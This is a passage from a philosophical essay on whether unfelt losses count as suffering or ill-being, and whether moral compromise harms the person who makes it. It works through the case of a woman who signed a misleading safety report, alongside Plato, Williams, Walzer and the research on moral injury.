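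It is even less clear that Corns should count the unwritten music as suffering, because it is hard to say which agency was disrupted. Being a composer is a role with its own norms, and Anna never took it on. The roles she did take on are going well. She probably wrote some music before she was thirty-five, so she may have had a modest form of musical agency that has since lapsed. But people often drop hobbies and roles, such as playing an instrument at school, and if every such lapse counted as a significant disruption, we would all be suffering.

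The signature is a better case for Corns. An employer who presses someone to mislead makes it very difficult for her to be both an honest professional and an employee in good standing. Anna may therefore have suffered when she signed, even if she mostly felt relief. One could object that she was able to refuse, so her agency was intact and she misused it. Even if she did suffer at thirty-five, Corns would need to identify something that is still disrupted at sixty to show that she still suffers. Stump can say more simply that Anna's life still includes the wrong. The two kinds of objective account therefore disagree about Anna nearly as much as they disagree with Brady, and anyone who thinks she suffers because of the music must appeal to flourishing.

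### Brady's argument from remorse and grief

In 2025 Brady put forward an argument meant to refute all objective accounts together. It relies on the idea that some suffering is a virtue. Fitting remorse is an appropriate response to having done wrong, and it moves people to apologise and make amends more reliably than the mere belief that they ought to, because a feeling is harder to ignore or explain away. Pain does a similar job for the body. Paul Brand tried to build a system that would warn people of bodily damage without hurting them, and it didn't work. The argument then runs as follows:

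1. On any objective account, something is suffering to the extent that it undermines some objective feature of a person, such as her agency or her flourishing.
2. If something promotes that feature, it cannot be suffering on that account.
3. Fitting pain and remorse promote every such feature.
4. Fitting pain and remorse are genuine suffering.
5. Therefore objective accounts of suffering are false.

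Corns would reject the claim that whatever promotes agency can't be suffering. Her example is a dangerously obese person who goes hungry. The hunger disrupts the person's agency in one respect but is good for them as a biological agent overall. Brady replies that the benefit comes from eating less, and that if a pill could remove the hunger, the person should take it. He also accuses Corns of switching between one form of agency, which the hunger disrupts, and overall biological agency, which benefits.

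She says something similar about remorse. It would sometimes be wrong for wrongdoers to carry on undisturbed, so their agency should be disrupted until they have put things right. Brady thinks this misses his point, which is that remorse is agency working as it should, rather than a fitting breakdown of agency.

Troubled Anna's case suggests that both of them could be right. Her remorse might eventually get her to write to the regulator, which is agency working well, but it also keeps her awake until four, so she can't think clearly the next day. On Corns's theory, a significant disruption to one form of agency is enough for suffering, even if another form benefits. This is hardly a change of position, because she has said all along that a person's agency consists of many forms. So the premise seems to fail against Corns. It works better against someone who treats flourishing as a single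 overall condition, since remorse can't make that condition both better and worse on balance.

Brady could use a simpler case, though. A person might be in agony over what she has done, yet make amends within two days and never lose sleep or concentration. She suffers, but it is hard to identify anything her remorse has disrupted. Her case is much like that of the man who cries at night, and it counts against Corns's view without assuming that remorse is good for the person who feels it.

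The claim that remorse promotes every objective feature is also open to question. Someone who equated flourishing with enjoyment could reject it, though Brady answers that such a view is barely objective. But an objectivist might count enjoyment as one part of flourishing among several, and say that remorse improves Anna's moral condition but reduces her enjoyment. Also, even if remorse is the best response to her having signed, and she may well be in a better state with it than without it, it can still be a sign that something has gone wrong, because she would probably be better off still if she had never signed and had nothing to regret.

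The objectivist's remaining option is to deny that fitting remorse is suffering. Tate makes a similar claim about children. When a parent swats a child's hand away from an electrical outlet, or makes a teenager apologise for stealing, the child minds it very much, but Tate says we don't consider it suffering, because children need such experiences to grow up well. Brady finds this understandable in those examples, but offers grief as a counterexample. Social creatures need to mark and recover from great losses, and we would think considerably less of someone who felt nothing when a loved one died. So grief is part of a flourishing life, but it is also as clear a case of suffering as there is. Brady thinks only loyalty to a theory could lead anyone to deny that grief is suffering. This seems right, and it makes Tate's approach the least attractive of the three options.

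If the argument succeeds, it shows that some suffering does not damage agency or flourishing. That would refute Corns, who holds that people suffer when, and only when, something significantly disrupts their agency. But it wouldn't show that unfelt damage is never suffering. An objectivist could drop the "only when", agree that grief and remorse are suffering because of how they feel, and still say that the abused child suffers for another reason. To rule out that position, Brady needs examples like the banned drinking society, and an objectivist can answer that losing such a club is too trivial to compare with the child's abuse.

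### Infants, cognitive impairment and disability

When people cannot tell us whether they are suffering, theories can lead us to deny suffering that is there or ascribe suffering that isn't. Nelson cites Licia Carlson, who has described how people with intellectual disabilities face both mistakes. Some assume that people with these disabilities are doomed to suffer, so their lives are not worth living. Others assume that the most severely impaired cannot suffer at all, and value their lives less for that reason.

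Of the experiential accounts, Cassell's is the most likely to exclude people who are suffering. He thought that only persons can suffer, and that being a person requires a sense of self and the ability to find meaning in events. Tate points out that this excludes many children, as well as people with dementia or serious intellectual disabilities. On his account, a newborn recovering from surgery would be in pain but not suffering, which few parents would believe.

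Brady's definition is less demanding. In 2025 he used a dilemma to defend his claim that even infants can mind an unpleasant experience. If infants can't want to be warm, because warmth depends on their own mental states, they can't want much at all. If they can want to be warm, and their behaviour suggests that they can, there is no obvious reason why they can't also want an unpleasant feeling to stop. He extends this more tentatively to patients in a persistent vegetative state. The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp and his colleagues claim that brain imaging points to raw emotional feelings that such patients are not aware of having. If they are right, this supports theories on which feeling is enough for suffering, but not objective accounts, which would count these patients as suffering even if they felt nothing.

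Nelson proposes an experiential account of suffering designed to include infants. He defines suffering as a negative experience that the person can't make meaning of, which means they can't put it in a context that makes it seem less bad, or not bad at all. On this account, an infant in pain from heart surgery suffers more than an adult in the same pain, because the adult knows what the pain is for. Nelson also sees people enjoy standing up to their necks in an icy lake, where an infant would suffer. Because suffering results from an inability to make meaning, limited understanding can't rule out suffering in anyone who has unpleasant experiences. Greater understanding can also increase suffering, since it brings dread of the future and shame about the past. He concludes that intellectual ability alone doesn't show how prone someone is to suffering.

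Nelson's view handles infants well but has trouble with other cases. Nobody can find much meaning in an ordinary itch, so on this view ordinary itches would seem to be suffering. The penitent who sees her remorse as deserved, however, finds a good deal of meaning in it. If that makes the pain seem worthwhile to her, Nelson may have to say that she suffers little or not at all, which is close to Brady's problem with the same case.

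Flourishing-based accounts apply to everyone, conscious or not, but they can easily imply that people who are living well are suffering. If flourishing requires typical human abilities, anyone who lacks one suffers, even a deaf woman who is entirely happy with her life. Frush, Garland-Thomson and Tate (2025), in *Suffering Is Not Useless*, accept that this problem goes back to Aristotle, who excluded disabled people, women and slaves from full flourishing. They propose a more inclusive standard, based on how far a person realises her potential for good, given her own body and mind. Disabled people, and those who know them well, would help to judge this.

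They also argue that the rival theories do worse. A feeling-based theory may lead observers to ascribe suffering to a disabled person who looks uncomfortable and can't tell them otherwise. A value-based theory may miss the suffering of someone who can't describe what a good life would be for her. They think it may also imply that disabled people suffer merely because they can't do things that others around them value. Their example is a professor with a brain injury. A value-based theory would imply that he must be suffering, though he might find fulfilment in his faith or relationships.

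The warning about people who can't speak for themselves is a good one, but the professor seems an unfair example. If he is content, a value-based theory implies that he isn't suffering. Frush and colleagues also suggest that a flourishing-based account might treat chronic pain that resists treatment as a chance to strengthen one's character. The danger is that doctors might stop describing a patient as suffering if she bears daily agony admirably.

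### Accounts that combine feeling and circumstance

Several writers have tried to avoid choosing between subjective and objective accounts of suffering. Tate now thinks the division is part of the problem, and he notes that the two words have swapped meanings since the seventeenth century. He tentatively defines suffering as the experience of "a gap between how things are, and how things ought ...". He counts a person or a group as experiencing the gap if they either undergo it, as one undergoes a hardship, or perceive it. Emotions such as fear often accompany suffering, but he considers them incidental.

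Both Annas could suffer on this definition. Troubled Anna perceives a gap between what she did and what she should have done, and untroubled Anna undergoes the same gap without perceiving it. But how much counts as suffering depends on what "ought" means. Anna ought not to have signed the report, in the ordinary moral sense, but it is much less obvious that she ought to have become a composer. People are usually free to leave a gift unused, and if "ought" only means that her life would have been better with music in it, then nearly everyone is suffering, because nearly everyone could have led a better life. Tate calls his definition bare-bones and says it needs a theory of human nature, of culture, and of how culture interprets nature. He suspects that until someone supplies one, we will have to make do with several separate ideas of suffering, though he allows that these may be good enough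 for practical purposes.

A 2026 proposal answers Tate's call for a more complete theory with one based on personalism, a philosophical tradition centered on the dignity and relationships of persons. It defines suffering as an impediment to flourishing that arises from the absence of love or the violation of justice. On this view, human goods are universal but each person lacks them in her own way, so we need to know both what people in general require and what this person has lost. Under the proposal, other people should also respond to suffering by helping the sufferer make sense of what has happened, or by doing so for her if she can't, as with an infant or someone with advanced dementia.

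The proposal's reply to Brady's argument is that remorse and grief are proper responses that can lead to reconciliation or closer relationships, but they still disrupt enjoyment and work. They therefore impede flourishing in some respects while helping it in others. A cancer patient who has to give up her job may find a new purpose in mentoring younger colleagues, but losing the job is still a loss to her. This reply is close to Corns's answer about the many forms of agency and has the same strength. Another worry is that so broad a concept covers everything. The proposal's answer is that the concept, though too vague to use in laws on assisted dying, can still guide doctors and families at the bedside.

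The definition may be too narrow. One of its own examples is a patient with advanced motor neurone disease, fully conscious but unable to move or speak. That patient surely suffers, even with a devoted family and excellent care, and it is hard to see how the suffering arises from injustice or a lack of love. Anna's music raises the same difficulty. No one wronged her or failed to love her when she turned down the course, so the definition doesn't count the unwritten music as suffering, even for the version of her who lies awake over it.

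## The view that suffering is one bad among several

Brady and Corns could agree on every fact about Anna and still disagree over whether she suffers. A third position is that we should stop arguing about the word "suffering", use it only for what people feel, and count anything else that makes a life go badly separately, under its own name. On this view, an untroubled Anna isn't suffering, but she has an unused gift and a misleading report in her past, and we can ask whether each is bad for her, and how bad.

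The bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby defends a similar view about patients who have little or no consciousness. The Greenwall Foundation, a bioethics funder, quotes her view that worries about their unfelt suffering "are perhaps better described as concerns about harms or wrongs". For example, if nurses leave an unconscious man lying uncovered in a corridor, his daughter can complain that they are treating him without dignity. She doesn't need to claim that he is suffering, and leaving that claim out may make her complaint easier to act on.

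### Replacing the word with questions

Blumenthal-Barby also coauthored the 2025 paper *Is Suffering a Useless Concept?* with Nelson, Kious, Emily Largent and others. They describe patients in very different conditions who could all plausibly be called suffering, and argue that the word's ambiguity can lead to confusion and poor decisions. They propose that clinicians consider specific questions about the patient instead of relying on the word. According to the Greenwall Foundation, these questions cover physical pain, emotional and existential distress, and the patient's goals, values and flourishing.

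Some evidence suggests that the word needs this treatment. *Should Clinically Assisted Hydration and Nutrition Ever Be Withdrawn for a Neonate* describes an analysis that found 651 uses of "suffering" in 121 articles on paediatrics and bioethics over ten years. The word was used ambiguously, yet 52% of the uses served to influence a decision. Claims that a patient was suffering supported life-ending decisions about three times as often as life-extending ones (32% against 10%). These figures don't show that the word misled anyone, since children whose doctors are considering an end to treatment may well be in more distress than other children. A study of paediatric intensive care, which the Greenwall Foundation also summarises, provides more direct evidence. People there rarely defined suffering, and doctors used the word to change the goals of a child's care, while parents used it in various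 ways.

Each question has a separate answer in Anna's case, and nobody has to decide whether the answers add up to suffering. She isn't in pain, and she is distressed in only one version of the story. Signing went against her values in both versions, and the music may bear on her goals and her flourishing.

In their reply to the paper, Frush and colleagues agree that people often use the word "suffering" imprecisely, sometimes in ways that exploit patients and families. They would keep the concept but divide it into types, such as physical, social and existential suffering, each a lasting constraint on some aspect of flourishing. A patient with early amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a form of motor neurone disease, might have close relationships and a strong community. That patient could suffer physically and existentially but not socially.

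In practice the two sides are close, since both want doctors to say what kind of trouble a patient has. They differ over which kinds to call suffering. A doctor who followed Frush and colleagues could record Anna's unused gift as a type of suffering, while on the third position it would be a different kind of loss. The label matters if people respond more urgently to suffering than to other losses, and Kious thinks they are often wrong to do so.

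### How much distress adds

Kious imagines two men who arrive with equally serious heart attacks at an emergency department that can treat only one at a time. One man is terrified. The other, who has meditated for years, is calm. The terrified man is suffering more, but Kious thinks the doctor should toss a coin, because both men's claims depend on the threat to their lives and health. In another of his cases, two people are starving. One is so malnourished that she no longer feels any distress, while the other still feels a little. Kious says that if either has the stronger claim to help, the first does, because she is slightly more ill.

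He concludes that distress is mainly a sign of losses that matter and doesn't make them matter more. Medicine should therefore aim to address the problems that cause suffering. Giving weight to the suffering as well would count the same loss twice. Someone losing her job has reasons to fight for it, but her sadness isn't a further reason. If it were, people who became distressed about their own distress could keep increasing their claim on other people's help.

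Kious also points out that people don't always want to be rid of distress. One of his patients, whose sister had died, worried that antidepressants would stop him from grieving as he should. The version of troubled Anna who would refuse a pill for her remorse might understand his worry.

Kious gives distress a little weight of its own. It would be wrong to fill a stranger with terror using a hidden ultrasonic device, even if the device did him no other harm. But he thinks this weight should affect a decision only when other interests are evenly balanced or not involved. In the heart attack case they are evenly balanced, so by this rule the terrified man should, it seems, go first. The coin toss makes more sense as a matter of fairness. As Kious says, the calm man could reasonably complain about losing an equal chance of treatment just because he was less afraid. That complaint is about how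 to share scarce treatment, and the terror could still be very bad for the man who feels it.

Another of his examples is less convincing. Two soldiers have injured their smallest toes, one along five millimetres and the other along ten, and neither injury will affect how they function. The soldier with the smaller injury is also at high risk of moderate long-term anxiety unless he has surgery at once. Kious thinks the other soldier clearly has the greater claim. But most people would surely give up another five millimetres of little toe to avoid years of anxiety. Distress seems to matter more than his theory allows, at least when it lasts.

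If Kious is roughly right, though, the two Annas' losses matter about equally, because troubled Anna's sleeplessness adds little. This assumes that untroubled Anna has lost something. Some people doubt that leaving a gift unused is bad for someone who doesn't mind, even though they accept that starvation is bad for someone too ill to mind it. So the third position needs an account of which things, besides distress, are bad for people.

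### Kagan's problem

Kagan argued in *An Introduction to Ill-Being* that a theory of what is good for people doesn't supply an account of what is bad for them. Each good seems to need an opposite, and it is often unclear what that opposite is.

The opposite also has to be a positive bad (Kagan's word is "robust"), which makes a life worse in its own right. A missing good, like the chocolate Ash couldn't taste, is not enough. John Stuart Mill listed both pain and "the privation of pleasure" as bad. Heathwood replies in *Ill-Being for Desire Satisfactionists* (2022) that only pain is a plausible positive bad, because a lack of pleasure is bad only in comparison with pleasure.

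Heathwood sees a problem with treating ignorance as the opposite of knowledge, which is Kagan's example. There are infinitely many truths that even the most knowledgeable person will never know, so if every piece of ignorance were a bad, all our lives might be infinitely bad. Other candidates include false belief, unjustified belief, and belief that is both. The choice matters in Anna's case. If she never learned how good a composer she could have been, she is merely ignorant. If she has persuaded herself that she had no talent, she has a false belief about her own life. If she believes it because a teacher she trusted told her so, her belief is false but perhaps justified.

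The same difficulty arises for abilities. Anna never developed her gift for composing, but she presumably never developed whatever capacity she had for diving, woodcarving or Finnish either. If every undeveloped ability were a bad, everyone's life would contain an enormous number of bads. A list theorist could count only rare or important gifts, or only abilities that a person ruins, as a singer might ruin her voice by shouting. Each restriction needs a reason, and perfectionists, who think a good life consists in developing human capacities, may be better able to give one than list theorists.

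Wrongdoing is easier to classify. A sleeping person does nothing good and nothing wrong, so wrongdoing is more than an absence of moral goodness. If moral goodness is good for people, the signature is therefore a more natural candidate for a positive bad than the unwritten music.

Hedonists face the problem too, even though pain seems to be the obvious opposite of pleasure. Heathwood observes that nausea, dizziness and an itch one can't scratch are typically unpleasant without being painful. A hedonist who counted only pain would leave them out, and would probably leave out Anna's remorse too.

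### Frustrated desires and satisfied aversions

Kelley, in *Subjective Theories of Ill-Being*, suggests that theories based on people's attitudes have an advantage here, because attitudes tend to come in recognisable pairs, such as desire and aversion. Even so, desire theorists disagree about which bad corresponds to getting what one wants:

- On the frustration view, the bad is wanting something and not getting it.
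- On the aversion view, the bad is being averse to something that is in fact the case.

Most desire theorists have assumed the frustration view, that not getting what you want is bad for you. Kagan objected that someone who doesn't get what she wants has only missed an improvement in her well-being. Heathwood replies by comparing two sunless days. On the first, you don't care whether it is sunny, so the weather doesn't affect your well-being. On the second, you want sun. The second day seems worse for you, and since the first is neutral, the second must be bad for you, not just lacking a good. Kelley, in *What Should the Desire Theorist Say About Ill-Being?*, agrees that Kagan's objection fails, because once you want something, it matters to you whether it happens.

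Kelley rejects the frustration view for a different reason. Desire theorists often hold that nothing can be good for a person unless she has a positive attitude towards it. He argues that they should also hold that nothing can be bad for her unless she has a negative attitude towards it, and that a person can want something without minding its absence. A guest might want a second glass of wine but not mind when the bottle turns out to be empty. The frustration view implies that the lack of wine is still bad for her, which Kelley thinks desire theorists should find implausible by their own standards.

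Heathwood tentatively prefers the aversion view too. He argues that aversion is the true opposite of desire, while something's not being the case is not the opposite of its being the case. He also considers a view on which frustrated desires and satisfied aversions are both bad, and another on which they are the same thing. The example of the guest who doesn't mind about the wine is a reason to doubt that they are the same. On the aversion view, the second sunless day could still be worse than the first, because people who want sun usually also dislike cloud.

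Kelley's main example is Jason, who has always wanted to be an architect. He works hard and pays for expert training, but he lacks the ability, and his other talents go undeveloped. On the frustration view, his failure is bad for him because he wanted to succeed. On the aversion view, it is bad for him only if he is averse to not being an architect, as he presumably is. His undeveloped talents are not bad for him in themselves on either view, unless he wanted to develop them or minds that he didn't.

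Unlike Jason, who lacked the talent for architecture, Anna had the talent for composing, but she may have wanted to compose much less than he wanted to be an architect. Perhaps at thirty-five she wanted to compose but wasn't averse to a life without it. If so, the music she didn't write was a positive bad on the frustration view but only a missing good on the aversion view. Signing the report, however, was a positive bad on the aversion view, because she thought the report was misleading and was presumably averse to misleading people. At sixty, untroubled Anna may have no attitude to either the unwritten music or the signature, so whether anything is bad for her now again depends on whether past attitudes count.

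On the aversion view, what is bad for people depends on what they are averse to, and it can be bad for them without affecting their experience. In Parfit's example, a parent in exile is averse to their children's lives going badly, and those lives do go badly. On this view, that is bad for the parent, who never hears of it and feels nothing.

### The difference in numbers

Some invented numbers show how much it matters whether the unused gift is a missing good or a bad in its own right. Suppose the goods in untroubled Anna's life are worth 5, and using her gift would have added 3. Some philosophers think bads count for more than goods of the same size, so suppose one such view counts them double.

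| How the unused gift counts | Anna's life now | Her life had she used the gift | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a missing good | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| As a bad of 3, with the same weight as goods | 5 − 3 = 2 | 8 | 6 |
| As a bad of 3, with double weight | 5 − (2 × 3) = −1 | 8 | 9 |

In the last case, a contented woman has a life that is bad for her overall. This doesn't require a weight of two. If the unused gift is a bad of 3, any weight above 5/3, or about 1.7, brings her total below zero.

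We can use Woodard's idea of a neutral feature to test whether Anna's unused gift is a bad. Suppose another woman's life is just like untroubled Anna's, except that she never had a gift for music. Her life is also worth 5. If Anna's unused gift is only a missing good, the two women are equally well off. If it is a bad, Anna is worse off, and it would have been better for her to have no talent, since she wasn't going to use it. Troubled Anna might sometimes wish she had no talent, but it is hard to believe that having none would be better for someone who never thinks about music.

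Kelley agrees with Sumner that a lack of goods can't by itself make a person's well-being negative. Since negative well-being does seem possible, he thinks there must be some positive bads. Raibley (2022), in *Less than Zero?*, considers it formally possible to explain ill-being without positive bads, although he thinks some experiences are positive bads. One way would be to set a higher standard for a neutral life. If a life needed goods worth 6 to be neutral, Anna's 5 would put her at −1 without anything positively bad in her life. So a negative total alone doesn't show whether someone's life contains bads or just too few goods.

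The double weight needs a separate defence. Woodard asks whether going from a pain of 10 to a pain of 1 makes more difference to someone's well-being than going from a pleasure of 1 to a pleasure of 10. The question makes sense only if we can measure pleasure and pain without judging how much they matter. Some psychologists think people can match the intensity of different sensations, such as the loudness of a sound and the sweetness of a taste, and perhaps we could match the intensity of a pleasure and a pain in the same way. If adding both to a life made it worse overall, that would be some evidence that the pain counted for more.

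Woodard imagined half an hour in a warm bath and half an hour of being cold, and tried to compare the amounts of pleasure and discomfort. He couldn't reach a confident answer, and he suspected that his judgement of the amounts already reflected how much he thought they mattered. Comparing half an hour of cold with an unused gift for music would be harder still, although surveys might at least show what weights people would accept.

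### If relieving suffering comes first

Some ethical views give the relief of suffering priority over other ways of making lives better. Woodard quotes Karl Popper, who thought utilitarianism's greatest mistake was to treat suffering and happiness as morally symmetrical. He also quotes Mayerfeld, who imagines a drug that gives people a joy as intense as the pain that anaesthetics prevent, and thinks providing it would be less important than providing anaesthetics. If suffering covers only what people feel, such views give priority to troubled Anna's sleepless nights but not to the signature or the music. A health service that adopted such a view would have an urgent reason to help her sleep, but no such reason to pay for untroubled Anna to study composition.

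Someone might extend the priority given to suffering to all positive bads, whether or not anyone feels them. Suppose a service can either relieve distress worth 2 or help someone use a talent worth 3, and bads count double. If the unused talent is a missing good, relieving the distress is worth 4 and developing the talent is worth 3, so the distress comes first. If the unused talent is a bad, removing it is worth at least 6, so the talent comes first. A policy intended to put suffering first could then favour contented people with unused talents over people in distress.

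Popper's and Mayerfeld's claims give little support to this extension, because they compare suffering with happiness. A person can agree that preventing pain matters more than creating joy without having a view on losses that nobody feels. That person could double the weight of distress and count an unused gift only once, which would leave untroubled Anna at 2.

We also risk giving bads extra weight twice. Woodard and Mayerfeld point out that we may have stronger moral reasons to relieve suffering than to increase happiness by the same amount, even if both make the same difference to how well a life goes. Someone who doubles the bads when working out how well off Anna is, and then gives priority to relieving bads when deciding whom to help, needs a reason for each step.

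### Whether the dispute has only moved

Mayerfeld and Kious could accept the same list of bads and still disagree about what to do, since Mayerfeld thinks we have a strong duty to relieve distress and Kious thinks distress adds little. Separating the bads can therefore seem only to replace a dispute about definitions with one about how much each bad matters.

That is partly true, but people would still disagree about more than the weights. In the example, counting the unused gift as a bad took Anna from 5 to 2, and the extra weight then took her to −1. People who agree not to call an unused gift suffering still have to decide whether it is bad for her, and hedonists, desire theorists and list theorists will disagree about that as much as before.

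The separation makes some questions easier to answer. We can find out whether Anna sleeps, whether she wanted to compose, and whether she minds that she didn't. Kious's discussion of assisted dying shows why it can help to take such questions one at a time. People often justify assisted dying by appealing to suffering that nothing else can relieve. Kious thinks that distress alone can't justify breaking a duty as strong as the duty not to kill. But distress may reflect a patient's reasonable judgement that, given what matters to her, her life is not worth living, which he thinks could be sufficient justification. Her doctors would then have to consider whether her judgement was reasonable, which they couldn't learn from a rating of her distress.

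Using "suffering" only for what people feel also has a drawback, because rules about suffering will miss people who are harmed but feel no distress. A hospital that intervened only to relieve suffering would need another rule to protect a child who has known only abuse and no longer minds it. Kious's indicator has a similar limitation, since some losses cause no distress. A doctor who relied on it might hear about the music from troubled Anna, but would hear about it from untroubled Anna only if the doctor thought to ask.

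## Whether moral compromise harms the person who makes it

Suppose the doctor does ask, and untroubled Anna mentions the safety report as well as the music. Most people would say she was wrong to sign it, largely because doing so may have endangered others. But that doesn't show that signing it was bad for Anna. Philosophers have argued since Plato about whether wrongdoing harms the wrongdoer.

### Socrates and Polus

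In Plato's *Gorgias*, Socrates claims that it is worse to do injustice than to suffer it, and worst of all to do it and escape punishment. Polus, a young follower of the orator Gorgias, finds this ridiculous and brings up Archelaus, who became ruler of Macedon by murdering his uncle, his cousin and his seven-year-old half-brother. Archelaus now does whatever he likes, and Polus thinks any honest person would admit to envying him.

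It would be easy to answer that Archelaus must lie awake at night, but Socrates' argument doesn't depend on that. He gets Polus to agree that doing injustice is more shameful than suffering it, and then argues as follows:

1. If one thing is more shameful than another, it is either more painful or worse.
2. Doing injustice is more shameful than suffering it.
3. Doing injustice is not more painful than suffering it.
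4. Therefore doing injustice is worse.

Gregory Vlastos argued in *Was Polus Refuted?* (1967) that Polus could have avoided refutation by asking who feels the pain. An act can be shameful because other people find it painful to see or think about, and it can likewise be bad for the community without being bad for the person who does it. Archelaus's murders were dreadful for the victims and for Macedon, which seems enough to explain why they were shameful.

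Socrates also compares injustice to an illness of the soul and punishment to its treatment. A wrongdoer who avoids punishment is like a patient who refuses surgery because he is afraid of the pain. By this comparison, untroubled Anna is probably worse off than troubled Anna, who has at least noticed that something is wrong, whereas a hedonist would consider troubled Anna worse off.

However, illness is bad for us mostly because it hurts, shortens our lives or stops us from doing what we want, and Archelaus's injustice got him what he wanted. Socrates therefore also has to claim that a well-ordered character is good for a person in itself, which Polus has no reason to grant. The comparison also fits a tyrant better than it fits Anna. A man who murders a child for a throne presumably has something badly wrong with his character, while Anna may be a person of ordinary character who acted badly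 once.

A case from Litz and Walker (2025), in *Moral Injury*, makes it hard to accept Socrates' view that doing wrong is always worse than suffering it. Someone in East Germany told a close friend and neighbour about their work for democracy. The neighbour was an informer for the Stasi, the secret police, and recorded the conversations out of fear for their own safety. The Stasi imprisoned the campaigner and psychologically tortured them for years. Socrates' view implies that the neighbour was worse off than the campaigner. It is more believable that the neighbour's life also went worse in one respect because of what they had done.

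### George, Jim and integrity

Socrates was talking about injustice, but moral compromise might also be bad for a person because she acts against her own convictions. Bernard Williams gave the best-known examples in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973).

George is a chemist in poor health who can't find work, and his family is under strain. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the research with more enthusiasm. Jim is a botanist who arrives in a South American town as soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives. The captain offers Jim, as an honoured guest, the privilege of shooting one of them, in which case the others will go free. If Jim refuses, the soldiers will kill all twenty.

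Utilitarianism seems to imply that both men should accept. Williams thought this was wrong for George and probably right for Jim, but he objected in both cases to how utilitarians reach the answer. They count George's opposition to chemical weapons as one preference among everyone's, although it is one of the things his life is about. Williams thought that requiring a man to set aside his deepest commitments whenever other people's preferences outweighed them would alienate him from his own actions, and he called this an attack on the man's integrity.

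Williams was criticising a theory about what people ought to do. He wasn't claiming that taking the job would lower George's well-being, and the salary would certainly help. But his example can also support a claim about well-being. If part of a good life is acting on what one cares about, the job would be bad for George even if he got used to it, because he would spend his working days helping to make something he thinks should not exist.

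The claim that moral compromise harms the person who makes it is more plausible when the compromise wrongs no one else. Suppose a firm presses an observant Jewish employee to eat pork at a dinner with clients, and he gives in. He hasn't wronged anyone at the table, but even a colleague who sees no point in the rule can think that something bad has happened to the employee. A desire theorist can explain this without treating integrity as a separate good, because he strongly wanted not to eat pork.

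Terrible convictions pose a difficulty for this view. Jonathan Bennett discussed Huckleberry Finn, who helps a slave escape while sincerely believing he ought to turn him in, and feels bad afterwards. If acting against one's convictions is harmful to oneself, Huck harmed himself by doing a good thing. A defender of integrity could accept this and add that Huck's life went better overall. Or she could say that only acting against sound convictions is bad for a person, but then the harm seems to lie in doing wrong, which is Socrates' view again. Anna's conviction that a safety report shouldn't mislead people was sound, so signing a misleading one was bad for her on either version.

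### The contented wrongdoer

In 1751 David Hume described a "sensible knave" who thinks that honesty is usually the best policy but cheats whenever he can do it safely. Hume replied that decent people value their peace of mind and a satisfying view of their own conduct above anything the knave gains. He admitted that this wouldn't persuade someone who felt no aversion to cheating. The harm Hume describes depends on how a compromise makes a person feel, so Anna, who is untroubled, escapes it.

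People who distinguish moral value from personal value can also argue that doing right can require sacrifice. Suppose Anna had refused to sign and lost her job. We would admire her for giving something up. But if Socrates is right, she gave up nothing on balance, because signing would have been worse for her than unemployment. Refusing would have been merely prudent, like turning down a cigarette, and prudence doesn't seem to be what we admire in her.

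This is a good argument against the claim that doing wrong is worse for us than anything other people can do to us. But it is compatible with the weaker claim that signing was bad for Anna in one respect. If the job was worth 10 to her and a clean record was worth 2, refusing would still have left her 8 worse off.

Woodard's test, which replaces a feature of a life with a neutral one, can help separate the signature from its effects. In the neutral version, Anna was ill that day and a colleague signed instead. The same report went out, nobody was any safer, and Anna kept her job. Troubled Anna would surely prefer that version of her life, but it is less clear that untroubled Anna would be better off in it. Many of us would rather be the Anna who was ill, but perhaps only because we have a moral preference not to have done wrong.

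The weaker claim is therefore still defensible, but most of its support comes from theories that already count moral goodness or integrity as good for people. The main exceptions are desire theories that count the aversion Anna had at the time to misleading people.

### Compromises that were right to make

Michael Walzer imagines a harder case in *Political Action: The Problem of Dirty Hands* (1973). A politician wins office by promising to end a colonial war. When he arrives in the colony's capital, officials ask him to authorise the torture of a captured rebel leader, who probably knows where bombs are hidden in apartment buildings around the city. The politician believes torture is always wrong, but he gives the order for the sake of the people in the buildings.

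Walzer thought that such a politician might do the right thing and still be guilty of a moral crime. The politician's guilt also shows that he has scruples, since a man without them would have given the same order and felt no guilt. A utilitarian can reply that if the order was right, the politician has nothing to be guilty about, though his guilt may be useful if it makes him reluctant to order torture again. Walzer thought this reply left out the wrong done to the prisoner. He wanted the politician to face some punishment for it, and he admired the revolutionaries in Albert Camus's play *The Just Assassins*, who kill for their cause and accept that they must die for it. But usually nobody is in a position to punish a politician.

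The politician is then left with a moral debt, but it isn't obvious that owing it is bad for him. Financial debts are bad for people mainly because they have to pay them or worry about paying them. A politician who never thinks about the prisoner again neither makes amends nor worries. On the other hand, if having dirty hands is bad for him, we can say that he gave up something of his own for the city, much as a rescuer might give up her health. Some people do seem to see such decisions this way.

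If shooting a captive would be bad for Jim, then by refusing he would be protecting himself while nineteen more people died. Any harm to him seems far too small to justify that. He would probably feel what Williams called agent-regret for the rest of his life, but most of us would still hope that he accepted the captain's offer.

Many people in psychological studies of moral compromise are more like Jim than like Archelaus. Griffin, Warner and colleagues (2026) point out in *The role of measurement in moral injury care* that a nurse who limits treatment during a mass-casualty event may follow every professional rule and still feel that she has violated her duty to care for people.

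### Moral distress and moral injury

Two terms are common in this research, and authors define both in several ways. The first, moral distress, originally described a problem in nursing. *Moral trauma, moral distress, moral injury, and moral injury disorder* (VanderWeele, Wortham and colleagues, 2025) quotes Andrew Jameton's original definition, in which moral distress arises when someone knows the right thing to do but institutional constraints make it nearly impossible. Jameton distinguished this from moral dilemmas, in which it is unclear what is right. He thought that talk of dilemmas placed too little blame on hospitals.

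Moral injury is lasting guilt, shame, or loss of trust or meaning after doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something one believes is seriously wrong. According to Litz and Walker, the psychiatrist Jonathan Shay introduced the term in 1994 for Vietnam veterans whose leaders had betrayed them in combat. In 2009 Brett Litz and his colleagues widened it to include what soldiers had done themselves.

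VanderWeele and colleagues define moral injury as moral distress that persists. Litz and Walker distinguish the two by how severe the symptoms are and whether they seriously interfere with the person's life. Troubled Anna has lain awake over the report for years, so she has a moral injury on the first definition. On the second, she might have only moral distress if she still works, sees her friends and copes.

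Moral injury and moral compromise overlap only partly. A soldier whose commander lies to him may have a moral injury without having compromised anything. VanderWeele and colleagues would also count someone as morally injured if their faith in God's goodness never recovered after an earthquake. Conversely, untroubled Anna compromised without any distress. We can therefore learn about compromise from studies of moral injury mainly where they separate what people did from what others did to them.

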